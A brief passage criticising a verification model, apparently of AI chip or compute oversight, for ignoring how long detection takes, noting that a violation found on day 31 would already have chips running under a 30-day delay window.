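The model also doesn't measure how long detection takes. An attempt that inspectors uncover on day 31 counts the same as one uncovered on day 2, even though with a 30-day delay window the chips would already be running by day 31.
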